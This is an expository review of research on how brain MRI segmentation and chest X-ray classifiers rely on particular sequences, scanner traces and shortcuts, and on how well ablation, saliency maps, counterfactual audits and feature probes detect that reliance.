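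Changing the tumour's shape on FLAIR would not have affected this network, even though that shape predicted the grade fairly well. A sequence can therefore be informative without a particular model using it. Doctors' habits don't establish which sequences a model uses either. One neurosurgeon in the study reported spending 90% of the time on T1c, but a model trained on the same scans may weight the sequences differently.

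### Similar accuracy, different reliance

In *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation*, Kumar and Aggarwal (2026) blanked one sequence at a time in the input to three networks with similar accuracy.

| | nnU-Net | SwinUNETR | VT-UNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Dice with all sequences | 0.894 | 0.903 | 0.891 |
| Loss for whole tumour without FLAIR | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
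| Loss for tumour core without T1c | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Loss for enhancing tumour without T1c | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

All three networks almost completely failed to outline enhancing tumour without T1c, the sequence that reveals it. Without FLAIR, the drop in performance differed threefold between networks. A hospital that sometimes lacks FLAIR would do best with SwinUNETR, but it couldn't have learned this from the accuracy figures.

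Kumar and Aggarwal also added connections that let each network learn how strongly to mix its features. In most versions, this increased reliance on the sequence a radiologist would use, which they interpret as better clinical grounding. Accuracy also rose slightly. But in one version of nnU-Net, the whole-tumour loss without FLAIR rose from 0.31 to 0.46, so relying more on the clinically correct sequence can make a model more vulnerable if the hospital changes that sequence.

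Rankings differ between studies too. *BMDS-Net* (2026) also blanked one sequence at a time, and losing T2 hurt every model most. Yet retraining suggests that T2 is largely dispensable. In *Modality redundancy for MRI-based glioblastoma segmentation*, models trained on T1c alone matched those trained on the full set for enhancing tumour and tumour core, and models trained on T1c and FLAIR matched them for whole tumour. The nnU-Net model did significantly better when trained on the three sequences other than T2 than on all four. A model trained with T2 can still come to depend on it, so altering a sequence may do serious harm even if the task doesn't require it.

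In *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy*, Chopra and Kurt (2026) measured both Shapley values and the effect of retraining. In their four-sequence model, FLAIR had the highest Shapley value (0.336), followed by T1c (0.258). They also trained ten models, each on one or two sequences.

| Training sequences | Average Dice |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.687 |
| T1c and FLAIR | 0.676 |
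| T1c and T2 | 0.650 |
| T1c | 0.589 |
| T1 and T1c | 0.587 |

The model trained on T1c and T2 scored only 0.037 less than the full model, although it lacked FLAIR, the sequence with the highest Shapley value. The five best models all used T1c. For a developer choosing which sequences to scan, T1c therefore seems more important than FLAIR, the reverse of their Shapley ranking. The test set had only 28 patients, and the difference between the two best pairs of sequences was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

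Even retraining the same network design can change how it ranks the sequences. In *Here Comes the Explanation*, Ren, Heras Rivera and colleagues (2025) found that four types of network with nearly equal Dice scores relied on the sequences to different degrees, and that the Shapley values also varied between copies trained on different parts of the data. In *Can You Trust Your Model?*, Ren, Low and colleagues (2026) warn that the spread among a few such copies can give a misleading impression of how well a model's ranking matches clinical practice.

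*Clinical Interpretability of Deep Learning Segmentation Through Shapley-Derived Agreement and Uncertainty Metrics* (2025) uses unstable rankings as a warning of poor outlines. It trained five copies of each of four networks and ranked the sequences separately for every patient. Patients whose rankings varied more between copies tended to have worse outlines. The correlation between ranking variation and outline quality ranged from −0.35 to −0.60, depending on the network.

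This can't be used to detect failures in new patients, because calculating a Dice score requires the correct outline. The correlation may also partly result from how Shapley values are calculated. They add up to the model's Dice score with all four sequences minus its score with none, so when the score with all four is low, the four values are likely to be close together, and small random differences can change their order.

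### A blank channel is unfamiliar too

A large drop in score after blanking a sequence doesn't prove that the sequence held irreplaceable information. Öchsner, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR*, separated the loss of information from the effect of the blank itself. They trained nnU-Net models on 848 patients and tested them on 403 from a hospital excluded from training. One model saw all four sequences in every training example, another had FLAIR blanked in 35% of the examples, and a third never received FLAIR. The scores are medians for the whole tumour.

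| Training | Dice with FLAIR | Dice without FLAIR | Average volume error without FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sequences | 0.955 | 0.604 | −45.6 mL |
| FLAIR sometimes blank | 0.956 | 0.926 | +0.8 mL |
| No FLAIR | – | 0.935 | +0.8 mL |

Removing FLAIR lowers the first model's Dice by 0.351, which is FLAIR's removal importance. The third model reaches a Dice of 0.935 without FLAIR, so missing information accounts for only about 0.02 of that drop. The remaining 0.33 comes from giving the first model a kind of input it had never encountered.

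Developers usually rescale each scan so that its average brightness is zero, so a blank channel of zeros represents a brain of uniform brightness. Suppose one unit in the network computes T2 minus FLAIR to recognise free fluid, and treats any result above 1 as fluid rather than tumour.

| | T2 | FLAIR | T2 − FLAIR | T2 − blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oedema | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Free fluid | 3 | −2 | 5 | 3 |

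With the blank, oedema also exceeds 1, so the network excludes it from the tumour. Retraining could raise the cut-off to 2.5, which would separate the two again. The real network's internal calculation is unknown, but its errors fit this pattern. It underestimated the tumour's volume and mostly missed oedema.

This weakness is worse for Shapley values, because 15 of the 16 subsets leave at least one channel blank. Chopra and Kurt filled missing channels with the average brightness inside the brain from the training data instead of zeros, but no scanner produces a brain of uniform brightness either. They note that Shapley values depend on how the analyst represents a missing input.

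Training with occasional blanks barely reduced performance when FLAIR was available, so it is a reasonable precaution for a hospital that sometimes lacks the sequence. However, Öchsner and colleagues did not test degraded FLAIR scans, and their training and test images had all gone through standardised preprocessing.

Losing a sequence in practice may do less harm than these experiments suggest. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* found no significant difference between patients with complete and incomplete scans for any of three algorithms. For glioblastoma, nnU-Net's median whole-tumour Dice was 0.96 with incomplete scans and 0.94 with complete ones. But only 14 patients with low-grade tumours had complete scans, and the two groups were different patients, whose tumours may not have been equally hard to segment. Öchsner and colleagues avoided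 this second problem by blanking a sequence in the same patient.

### When an altered sequence is worse than a missing one

Some networks can leave out a sequence if the software marks it as missing. One design processes each sequence separately and averages the features from those available. Suppose T1, T1c, T2 and FLAIR give tumour scores of 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 for a voxel, and the network labels the voxel as tumour if the average is at least 0.7.

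| FLAIR scan | Average | Marked as tumour? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | yes |
| Missing and marked as missing | 0.8 | yes |
| Altered, so that its score is 0 | 0.6 | no |

An altered scan can do more harm than a missing one because the network still uses it. But a FLAIR scan with a slightly longer echo time still shows most of what it showed before, and a network may do better with it than without it. Removal importance can't determine which is worse because it measures only the effect of a missing scan. Simulating different echo times, as Posselt and colleagues did, measures the effect of the alteration.

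*Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues, 2026) points out that networks built to handle missing sequences generally assume that the software correctly identifies which ones are missing. In automated hospital systems, however, a file may contain only zeros, or a scan may be too corrupted to use, without being flagged. Using 103 patients' scans, some deliberately corrupted, the team trained a network to outline stroke damage and other white matter lesions. The network learned to weight each sequence separately at every location.

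The network still performed well despite extreme noise, severely uneven brightness and sequences wrongly marked as present. But all the scans came from one Siemens scanner, and the corruptions were drastic. A sharp, clean image with an unfamiliar echo time is harder to recognise as a problem, and this experiment doesn't show whether the network would give such an image less weight.

*AMGFormer* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes a component meant to stop errors from corrupted sequences spreading through the network. The paper reports that accuracy varies by less than 0.5% across all 15 possible combinations of available sequences, compared with more than 40% for existing methods. This is surprising for enhancing tumour, which a radiologist identifies by its brightness on T1c. Seven of the 15 combinations lack that sequence, so the network would have to infer the enhancement from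 other signs.

### The counterfactual context audit

Hospitals seldom have correct tumour outlines for new scans, so they need a warning of model errors that doesn't require them. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* compares a model's tumour outlines on clean scans with its outlines on artificially corrupted copies. The overlap measures how stable the outlines are, but the model can make the same mistake on both scans.

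Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, make a similar comparison inside the network. The first half of a segmentation network turns the scans into many feature maps, and the second half turns those maps into an outline. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of each map reflect a scan's overall style, including some effects of the scanner. The audit replaces them with the values μ′ and σ′ from a training scan:

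new value = σ′ × (old value − μ) / σ + μ′

If a map has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 14 is two standard deviations above the mean. If the training scan's mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 3, that value becomes 12. The network then redraws the outline. The audit does this with four different training scans, and the warning score is 1 minus the average Dice between the new outlines and the original.

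In a linear model, the change in output would be weight times displacement, so the audit covers both factors of the risk, not just importance. But it requires a scan made with the new protocol. It also requires access to the network's internal features, so a hospital with a closed commercial product would depend on the vendor to run it.

Le and colleagues trained networks on each of two glioma datasets and tested them on both, which gave four settings. They counted the worst 20% of outlines in each setting as failures. The AUC measures how well a warning score ranks failures above successes. Entropy measures how uncertain the network's voxel probabilities are, and the ensemble score measures disagreement among three separately trained networks.

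| Warning signal | Networks | Average AUC | Failures caught by reviewing 20% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 56% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 3 | 0.872 | 65% |
| Audit | 1 | 0.873 | 64% |
| Audit and entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 67% |

The audit and the ensemble performed about equally well. In the largest test, on 357 patients from the other dataset, the ensemble scored slightly higher (0.899 against 0.893). Combining the audit with entropy gave the best average, but the team chose that combination on the same data, so it needs an independent test. Even with this combination, reviewing a fifth of cases would miss a third of the failures.

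The team also tried training a network to give the same outline whichever style it received. Segmentation did not consistently improve, and the audit became worse at detecting failures. A likely reason is that such training can make a network give the same outline across styles even when that outline is wrong, which removes the disagreement that the audit measures. A developer who trains for robustness should therefore check whether the warning system still works.

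A high audit score can come from a new scanner or from a different kind of patient, because feature means and standard deviations also contain information about disease. A simple classifier predicted tumour grade from them with an accuracy of 0.77. A high score is therefore only a reason to have an expert look at the case.

### Sequences that look different in every dataset

A ranking of sequences is useful at another hospital only if the model represents FLAIR there in roughly the same way. Luu and Tuchinov (2026), in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, tested this on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of scans and reused for many tasks. They passed 4,167 scans from 17 public brain MRI datasets through eight encoders, ranging from simple image statistics to four foundation models. They left the encoders unchanged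 and trained only a linear classifier on the resulting features to recognise whether a scan was T1, T1c, T2 or FLAIR.

When training and test scans came from the same dataset, accuracy was 0.84 to 0.97. When the classifier was trained on 16 datasets and tested on the seventeenth, accuracy fell to between 0.44 and 0.55 for six of the eight encoders.

| Encoder | Same dataset | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|
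| Untrained network | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| BrainIAC (brain MRI) | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM (brain MRI) | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| SAM-Med3D (many organs) | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| 3DINO (many organs) | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The two models trained on brain MRI were not significantly better on unseen datasets than a network with random weights. The models trained on many organs did better, perhaps because they had seen more scanners and protocols, but two models of each kind are too few to establish that.

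The features reveal which dataset a scan came from, but this does not seem to explain the failure, because 3DINO identified the dataset best and also transferred best. Luu and Tuchinov trace the failure to differences between datasets in how the features separate the sequences. Suppose that FLAIR differs from T1 by 2 units on feature 1 in dataset A, and by 2 units on feature 2 in dataset B. A classifier trained on A uses feature 1, so it cannot separate the sequences in B, where feature 1 is the same for both. Subtracting each dataset's average does not fix this, because it shifts all of that dataset's scans by the same amount.

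The researchers tried four of the usual methods for removing or aligning dataset differences on all eight encoders, and none of the 32 combinations significantly improved recognition of the sequence. Removing the features that identify a dataset also removed information about the sequence, because the two overlap. Alignment did help one encoder recognise a patient's sex, where part of the failure was a simple shift.

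A change in preprocessing had a larger effect. Rescaling brightness by percentiles instead of by mean and standard deviation raised the score of MedicalNet, an older encoder, from 0.44 to 0.60 on unseen datasets. The opposite change lowered 3DINO's score from 0.72 to 0.62.

The datasets differed in patients and diseases as well as scanners, so these losses aren't due only to acquisition shift. The experiment also tested frozen features with a linear classifier, and a fully trained tumour model might perform better. Still, the results are a reason to measure sequence importance again at each new hospital rather than copy a published ranking.

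Luu and Tuchinov also tried to predict, without labels, which datasets an encoder would fail on. They grouped each new dataset's scans into clusters and scored how well the differences between clusters matched, in direction, the differences between sequences in the training data. The correlation between this score and accuracy, computed separately for each encoder, averaged 0.37, compared with 0.03 for the classifier's confidence. It was much higher for 3DINO (0.79) and SAM-Med3D (0.92), whose features separated the sequences into clear clusters.

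## Chest X-rays: whether explanations reveal reliance on the scanner or hospital

A brain MRI model receives each sequence in a separate channel, so a tester can blank one and measure how much performance drops. This isn't possible with a chest X-ray, where signs of disease, marks added by the radiographer and traces of the machine's processing all share the same pixels. To find out which of these a model uses, developers often turn to explanations, most commonly saliency maps. If a map showed that a model relied on traces of the machine instead of the lungs, a hospital could reject the model before it harmed anyone.

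### Pneumonia models in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from one or two American hospital systems and tested them on images from others. They had 112,120 images from the National Institutes of Health (1.2% labelled as pneumonia), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York (34.2%) and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana (1.0%). The table gives the AUCs.

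| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained at a single hospital performed significantly worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The drops in performance in Indiana were not significant, but only 39 images there showed pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop.

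The model scored 0.931 on the combined test, but only 0.733 on the NIH images and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai ones. The combined test is easier because recognising the hospital helps, so the higher score does not show that more varied training data improved the model. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the others from NIH, so a rule that ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs.

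A network trained to recognise the hospital was right on 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. To test whether pneumonia models use this information, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of these cases between the two hospitals varied.

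| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a stronger predictor of the diagnosis, the models did better at the two hospitals they were trained on and worse in Indiana. When the disease was equally common at both training hospitals, the models scored almost the same there as in Indiana. Since the researchers varied only the link between hospital and disease, this is strong evidence that the models used the hospital as a shortcut. It doesn't show which traces of the hospital they used.

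The team made activation maps of the network that recognised hospitals. These maps divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and estimate how strongly each square indicates one hospital. On 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 squares each identified NIH with at least 95% certainty, and no image had fewer than 21 such squares. The corners contributed most. On some images, the maps highlighted a metal token that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left or right. The token is an obvious shortcut, but the maps also indicated that the network could recognise the hospital without it. Zech and colleagues suspect that the network also used subtle differences in acquisition protocol, image processing or compression. However, each square draws on a wide area around it, so the squares are not 49 independent tests.

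The same problem can arise within one hospital. A network identified whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from the wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm ones, and the archive stored the Fujifilm images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could use the make of machine as a shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images.

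Scanner differences don't explain all of the drop in performance between hospitals. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai's labelling software also applied the pneumonia label more readily.

### COVID-19 models and cues outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such detectors in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* to find out what the detectors had learned.

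DeGrave and colleagues' first dataset combined 408 images from a repository of COVID-19 cases, many taken from scientific publications, with the 112,120 NIH images. Their second dataset was meant to be cleaner, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images all from the Valencia region of Spain, though from different collections and periods. They trained models on each dataset and tested them on both. They report that the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 when models trained on one dataset were tested on the other, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the opposite direction. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the better case, and simpler networks lost at least as much.

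The direction of the X-ray beam may explain why even the Spanish data were a problem. The beam can pass through the chest from back to front or from front to back, which changes the apparent size and position of the organs. In the Spanish data, 58.1% of positive images and 4.7% of negative images were front-to-back. A rule that labels all front-to-back images positive and all others negative would have a sensitivity of 58.1% and a specificity of 95.3%. The AUC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of the two, here 0.77. The same rule would have done worse than guessing on the other dataset, where 26% of images in the COVID-19 repository and 40% of those at NIH were front-to-back.

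To see what the models used, the team made saliency maps with a method called expected gradients. It compares the image x with reference images x′, in this case COVID-negative images from the training data:

importance of pixel i = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × gradient at pixel i

The average covers many reference images and many points on the path between each one and x. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted left-right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. For one positive image, the map was brightest in the bottom corners, and for another it highlighted only the diaphragm.

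The team also trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. To make a negative image look positive, the networks made the lungs more opaque, which is a real sign of COVID-19. But they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually assigned the altered images to the other class. In *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave told Physics World that the generative networks must therefore have changed features the detectors used. The inference is sound, but because the lungs and the markers changed together, it doesn't show which of them mattered.

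Editing one feature of an X-ray at a time can show whether a model relies on it. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. Separately, they moved the shoulders in a negative image into the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images.

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
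| Negative image receives the positive marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Shoulders moved in a negative image | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.001% | 0.8% |

As a control, the team made 1,000 random substitutions of the same size for each edit. The reported p-values imply that at most four of each 1,000 changed the output as much as the deliberate edit. So the models responded to the markers and positioning that the maps had highlighted. However, the effect sizes come from individual images, and only one of the three edits brought the model close to changing its answer.

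DeGrave and colleagues also conclude that even an external test can mislead. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the beam at new hospitals as well as at familiar ones. A model that uses such a cue would keep some of its accuracy wherever the cue still correlates with the disease. They conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance.

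### View, race and missed disease

These shortcuts may also affect groups of patients differently. Networks can recognise a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, which doctors can't do, and obvious differences in anatomy don't seem to explain how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, while networks given the images scored 0.92 to 0.99 even among patients with similar body-mass indexes.

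Lotter (2024) studied how X-ray acquisition settings affect both race prediction and underdiagnosis, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely calling a patient healthy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) credits this line of work with finding that technical parameters such as the view are major contributors to the recognition of race.

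A model that ignores race can still underdiagnose one racial group more than another if the groups differ in how often each X-ray view is used. Suppose a model misses 30% of sick patients on front-to-back images and 10% on back-to-front ones. If 70% of the sick patients in group A have front-to-back images, the model misses 24% of them. If 20% of those in group B do, it misses 14%. A separate threshold for each view could close the gap, much as a separate threshold for each machine did in mammography. Real gaps also have other causes. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* notes that the higher rate of underdiagnosis in Black patients tends to disappear once researchers account for differences in age, sex and disease.

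Explanations helped with a related problem in heart MRI. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* trained networks to predict race from heart scans, and the explanation maps highlighted mostly areas outside the heart. Cropping the images tightly around the heart reduced accuracy almost to chance, which confirmed that the networks relied mostly on those areas. Models that outline the heart became less biased when trained on cropped images, but some bias remained.

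### The case for explanations without external data

Choi, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Translating AI to Clinical Practice*, make the most direct argument for using explanations to anticipate acquisition shift. A test set from the training hospital contains the same biases as the training set, so testing on it cannot expose them. External images could, but developers often have none. An explanation lets developers compare the model's evidence with doctors' knowledge of the disease, which doesn't come from the biased dataset. They can therefore find a weakness during training, before anyone uses the model at a new hospital.

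Their main example is a CT model that predicts whether idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, will progress. The protocol called for patients to lie face down, but the hospital often scanned the sickest ones on their backs. Software rotated all the images to the same orientation, but the CT table still showed which way each patient had been lying. In cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest, sensitivity and specificity were both about 100%. On an independent test set they were 45.3% and 54.7%, no better than guessing, and the model was wrong about every patient scanned face up. Its attention maps had highlighted the table and the edge of the body.

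In this case the maps pointed to the real cause, and a developer could have made them without any outside images. The example works well partly because the table is a distinct object that is irrelevant to diagnosis, and it is a single case explained after the fact.

Choi and colleagues' other example is harder to judge. Two models distinguished this disease from similar ones, with AUCs of 0.972 and 0.943 on scans from the training sources. The more accurate model's maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, while the other's highlighted areas inside them. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the first model had learned an acquisition bias. They may be right, but they acknowledge that measuring how the models perform elsewhere would require data from a new source. The developers had also trained both models to focus on areas where fibrosis usually occurs, with more guidance for one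 than for the other. If training pushes a map towards the lungs, the map is only weak evidence that the model does not use traces of the scanner.

### Planted shortcuts

To judge an explanation, researchers need to know what the model uses. They can arrange this by planting a shortcut in the training images. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did so in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. Their shortcuts were a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a slight blur of the background. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age.

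They checked each network by adding the planted signal to images from other classes. If more than 85% of these moved into the class that went with the signal, they counted the network as dependent on it. If fewer than 10% moved for any class or signal, they counted it as normal. They could then ask three questions about an explanation:

- Does it mark the signal when the network depends on the signal and the image contains it?
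- Does it look unusual on an ordinary image, without the signal?
- Does it wrongly mark the signal when the network is normal?

Testers could use four kinds of saliency map to identify the tag and the stripes if they knew what to look for and used images that contained these signals. The maps worked less well for the blur. On ordinary images, maps of networks that relied on one of these signals did not differ enough from maps of normal networks to reveal the fault. The maps also tended to raise false alarms by highlighting a signal that normal networks ignored. These results support the decision by DeGrave's team to edit the markers instead of trusting the maps alone.

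Many maps fail to reveal reliance on a tag in images without one because they show only what contributed to the output for that image. Suppose a network's output is the evidence in the bones plus 5 × tag, where tag is 1 if the tag is present and 0 if it is absent. On an image without the tag, a method that multiplies each input by its weight gives the tag 5 × 0 = 0. The map therefore doesn't show the network's reliance on the tag, even though adding one would raise the output by 5.

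Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to decide whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. No type of explanation helped participants detect the classifier's dependence on a shortcut unless they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only for visible signals. This method measures how strongly a network responds to a property the user has named in advance. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than these participants did with dogs, but they would still need to suspect the right shortcut.

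Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, also tested explanations with planted shortcuts and reached a more favourable conclusion, because some of the methods identified the shortcuts. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. When researchers plant a shortcut and check whether an explanation marks it, they already know what the explanation should show. Adebayo and colleagues also got good results when they tested visible signals this way. Their negative results mostly come from cases where the tester doesn't know the signal, the image lacks it, or the signal has no clear outline. Results also depend on the explanation method, so the failure of one kind of map doesn't mean that all kinds fail.

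A hospital facing a software update usually doesn't know which property of the old images the model depends on, and has no images from the new version. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) finds that explanations often contain considerable information about a network's dependence on a planted signal, but in a form that people can't perceive. A program that analyses the explanation maps might therefore detect what a radiologist would miss, but it would need examples of networks with and without this dependence.

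### When the map sits on the lungs

A marker occupies one corner of the image, but noise, contrast and sharpness affect every pixel, including those that show disease. A map therefore can't separate these effects from the disease by location.

*Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2022) describes a network whose maps would have passed inspection, because it based its decisions on areas inside the lungs. The researchers then set every pixel outside the lungs to zero, which removed all the markers and borders. Performance did not change, and the network still tended to recognise where an image came from instead of whether the patient was ill. They traced the bias to differences in overall pixel values, not to text or symbols. Cropping helped with the heart scans because the misleading information lay outside the heart, but it can't help when that information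 lies in the organ itself.

Suppose a network adds 0.2 to its score for every grey level by which the lungs are brighter than normal. Pneumonia brightens them by 10 levels, and a new machine's processing brightens them by 15.

| Patient | Machine | Extra brightness | Added to the score | Area highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | Old | 10 | 2 | Lungs |
| Healthy | New | 15 | 3 | Lungs |

The healthy patient gets the higher score, and nothing in the map indicates a problem. The map shows where the evidence is, but the hospital needs to know which property of those pixels the network used.

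The choice of reference images can completely hide the scanner's influence. Expected gradients compares an image with reference images, so anything the scanner adds to both cancels out and receives no importance, as would a slice thickness that never varied in training. Reference images from a second scanner would avoid this, but a developer who has them can also test the model on them directly.

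Coarse maps also cannot show patterns that vary over a few pixels, such as fine noise and edge sharpening. Zech and colleagues shrank their images to 224 × 224 pixels, so each square of their 7 × 7 maps covers 32 × 32 pixels.

### Predictive features that people can't see

Some of the patterns that networks use would be meaningless to a radiologist even on a perfect map. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied nonrobust features in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. These patterns help to predict the right answer, but a tiny, carefully chosen change to the image can make them indicate a different one. The researchers allowed each pixel to change by at most 4/255, or 1.6% of the brightness range.

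They isolated the fragile features in four steps:

1. Train a network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image it classifies correctly, pick another class at random and make the tiny change that leads the network to choose that class.
3. Label the changed image with the new class.
4. Train a second network on these images and test it on unaltered ones with their true labels.

A specialist would think the new training set was mislabelled. For example, a healthy child's chest X-ray might be labelled "pneumonia" but still look healthy. Only the fragile patterns still match the labels, so if the second network does better than chance on real images, those patterns must be useful.

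It did so on all five image collections, which covered tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT and ultrasound. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) was 59.2% on the tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on the chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%.

Mouton and colleagues then trained networks to resist tiny changes to the images, which tends to reduce their reliance on fragile features. They compared these networks with normally trained ones on the original test images and on copies altered by noise, blur, compression or a change in contrast.

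| Balanced accuracy | Normal training | Training to resist tiny changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, original | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, altered | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, original | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, altered | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The normal networks did better on familiar images but much worse on altered ones. A developer who chooses a model by its score on the training hospital's images will therefore tend to choose one that uses fragile features. The two lung fibrosis models are consistent with this, since the one with the higher AUC had the more suspicious maps.

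The chest X-rays were the exception, because resistant training did not give the best results on their altered copies and the network that had learned only fragile features performed well on them. The study therefore gives little direct support for the idea that fragile features explain why pneumonia models fail. Its images were also only 32 × 32 pixels, far too small to preserve much of a real machine's noise or sharpening, and the alterations were generic rather than a change of scanner. Mouton and colleagues say that tests on independently collected images are still needed.

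On a CT slice of a right kidney, the resistant network's saliency map concentrated on relevant anatomy and stayed stable after a tiny change to the image. The other network's map looked almost like random noise and changed markedly. The noise may accurately show what that network uses, rather than being a flaw in the mapping method. A developer could measure how much a map changes under small alterations to the image without having to recognise anything in the map, but nobody has shown that this measure predicts how much performance a network loses on a new scanner.

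### Predicting the scanner from a model's features

A more direct test examines the model's internal features. The tester runs the unchanged model on images from several known scanners, records its features for each image, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the scanner from those features. If the probe succeeds on new patients, the features contain information about the scanner. Unlike a heatmap, a probe can detect contrast or noise spread over the whole image, and nobody has to recognise the pattern by eye. The patients need to be comparable across scanners, because if one scanner serves the intensive care unit, the probe may be detecting tubes and severe illness.

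Even if a probe can identify the scanner perfectly from a model's internal features, the model's answers may not depend on the scanner. Suppose two models compute the same internal features, h₁ and h₂, and switching from scanner A to scanner B adds 3 to h₂ without changing h₁.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2h₁ | 2h₁ + h₂ |
| Can a probe name the scanner? | Yes | Yes |
| Change in output on scanner B | 0 | 3 |

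The probe detects only the displacement. A developer who has the weights from the model's last step can multiply them by the displacement, which is more informative than the probe's accuracy alone.

Studies of race have met the same difficulty. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* points out that a model that can learn to identify race doesn't necessarily use it. The paper cites evidence that networks trained to diagnose a single chest disease encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. The network trained on photographs can't have learned race as a shortcut to a lung diagnosis, which suggests that such shortcuts contributed little, if anything, to the encoding in the diagnostic networks. A scanner probe needs a similar baseline, or a tester may attribute to medical training information that almost any network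 would pick up. Among the brain MRI encoders that Luu and Tuchinov compared, the one that identified the source dataset best also transferred best to new datasets.

Other evidence suggests that when information can be decoded from a model, this is sometimes a sign that the model may rely on it. According to Everyday AI, MIT researchers found that the models most accurate at predicting demographics also had the largest differences in diagnostic performance between groups. They think these models may be using demographic shortcuts. The finding is a correlation across models, so it doesn't establish that any particular model uses such shortcuts.

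Testers can also look for shortcuts in the training data before they have a model to explain. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 cases from the others, with an AUC significantly different from 0.5, the property is available as a shortcut. The test found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The test can miss shortcuts based on other properties, and finding a shortcut in the data doesn't prove that a particular model uses it.

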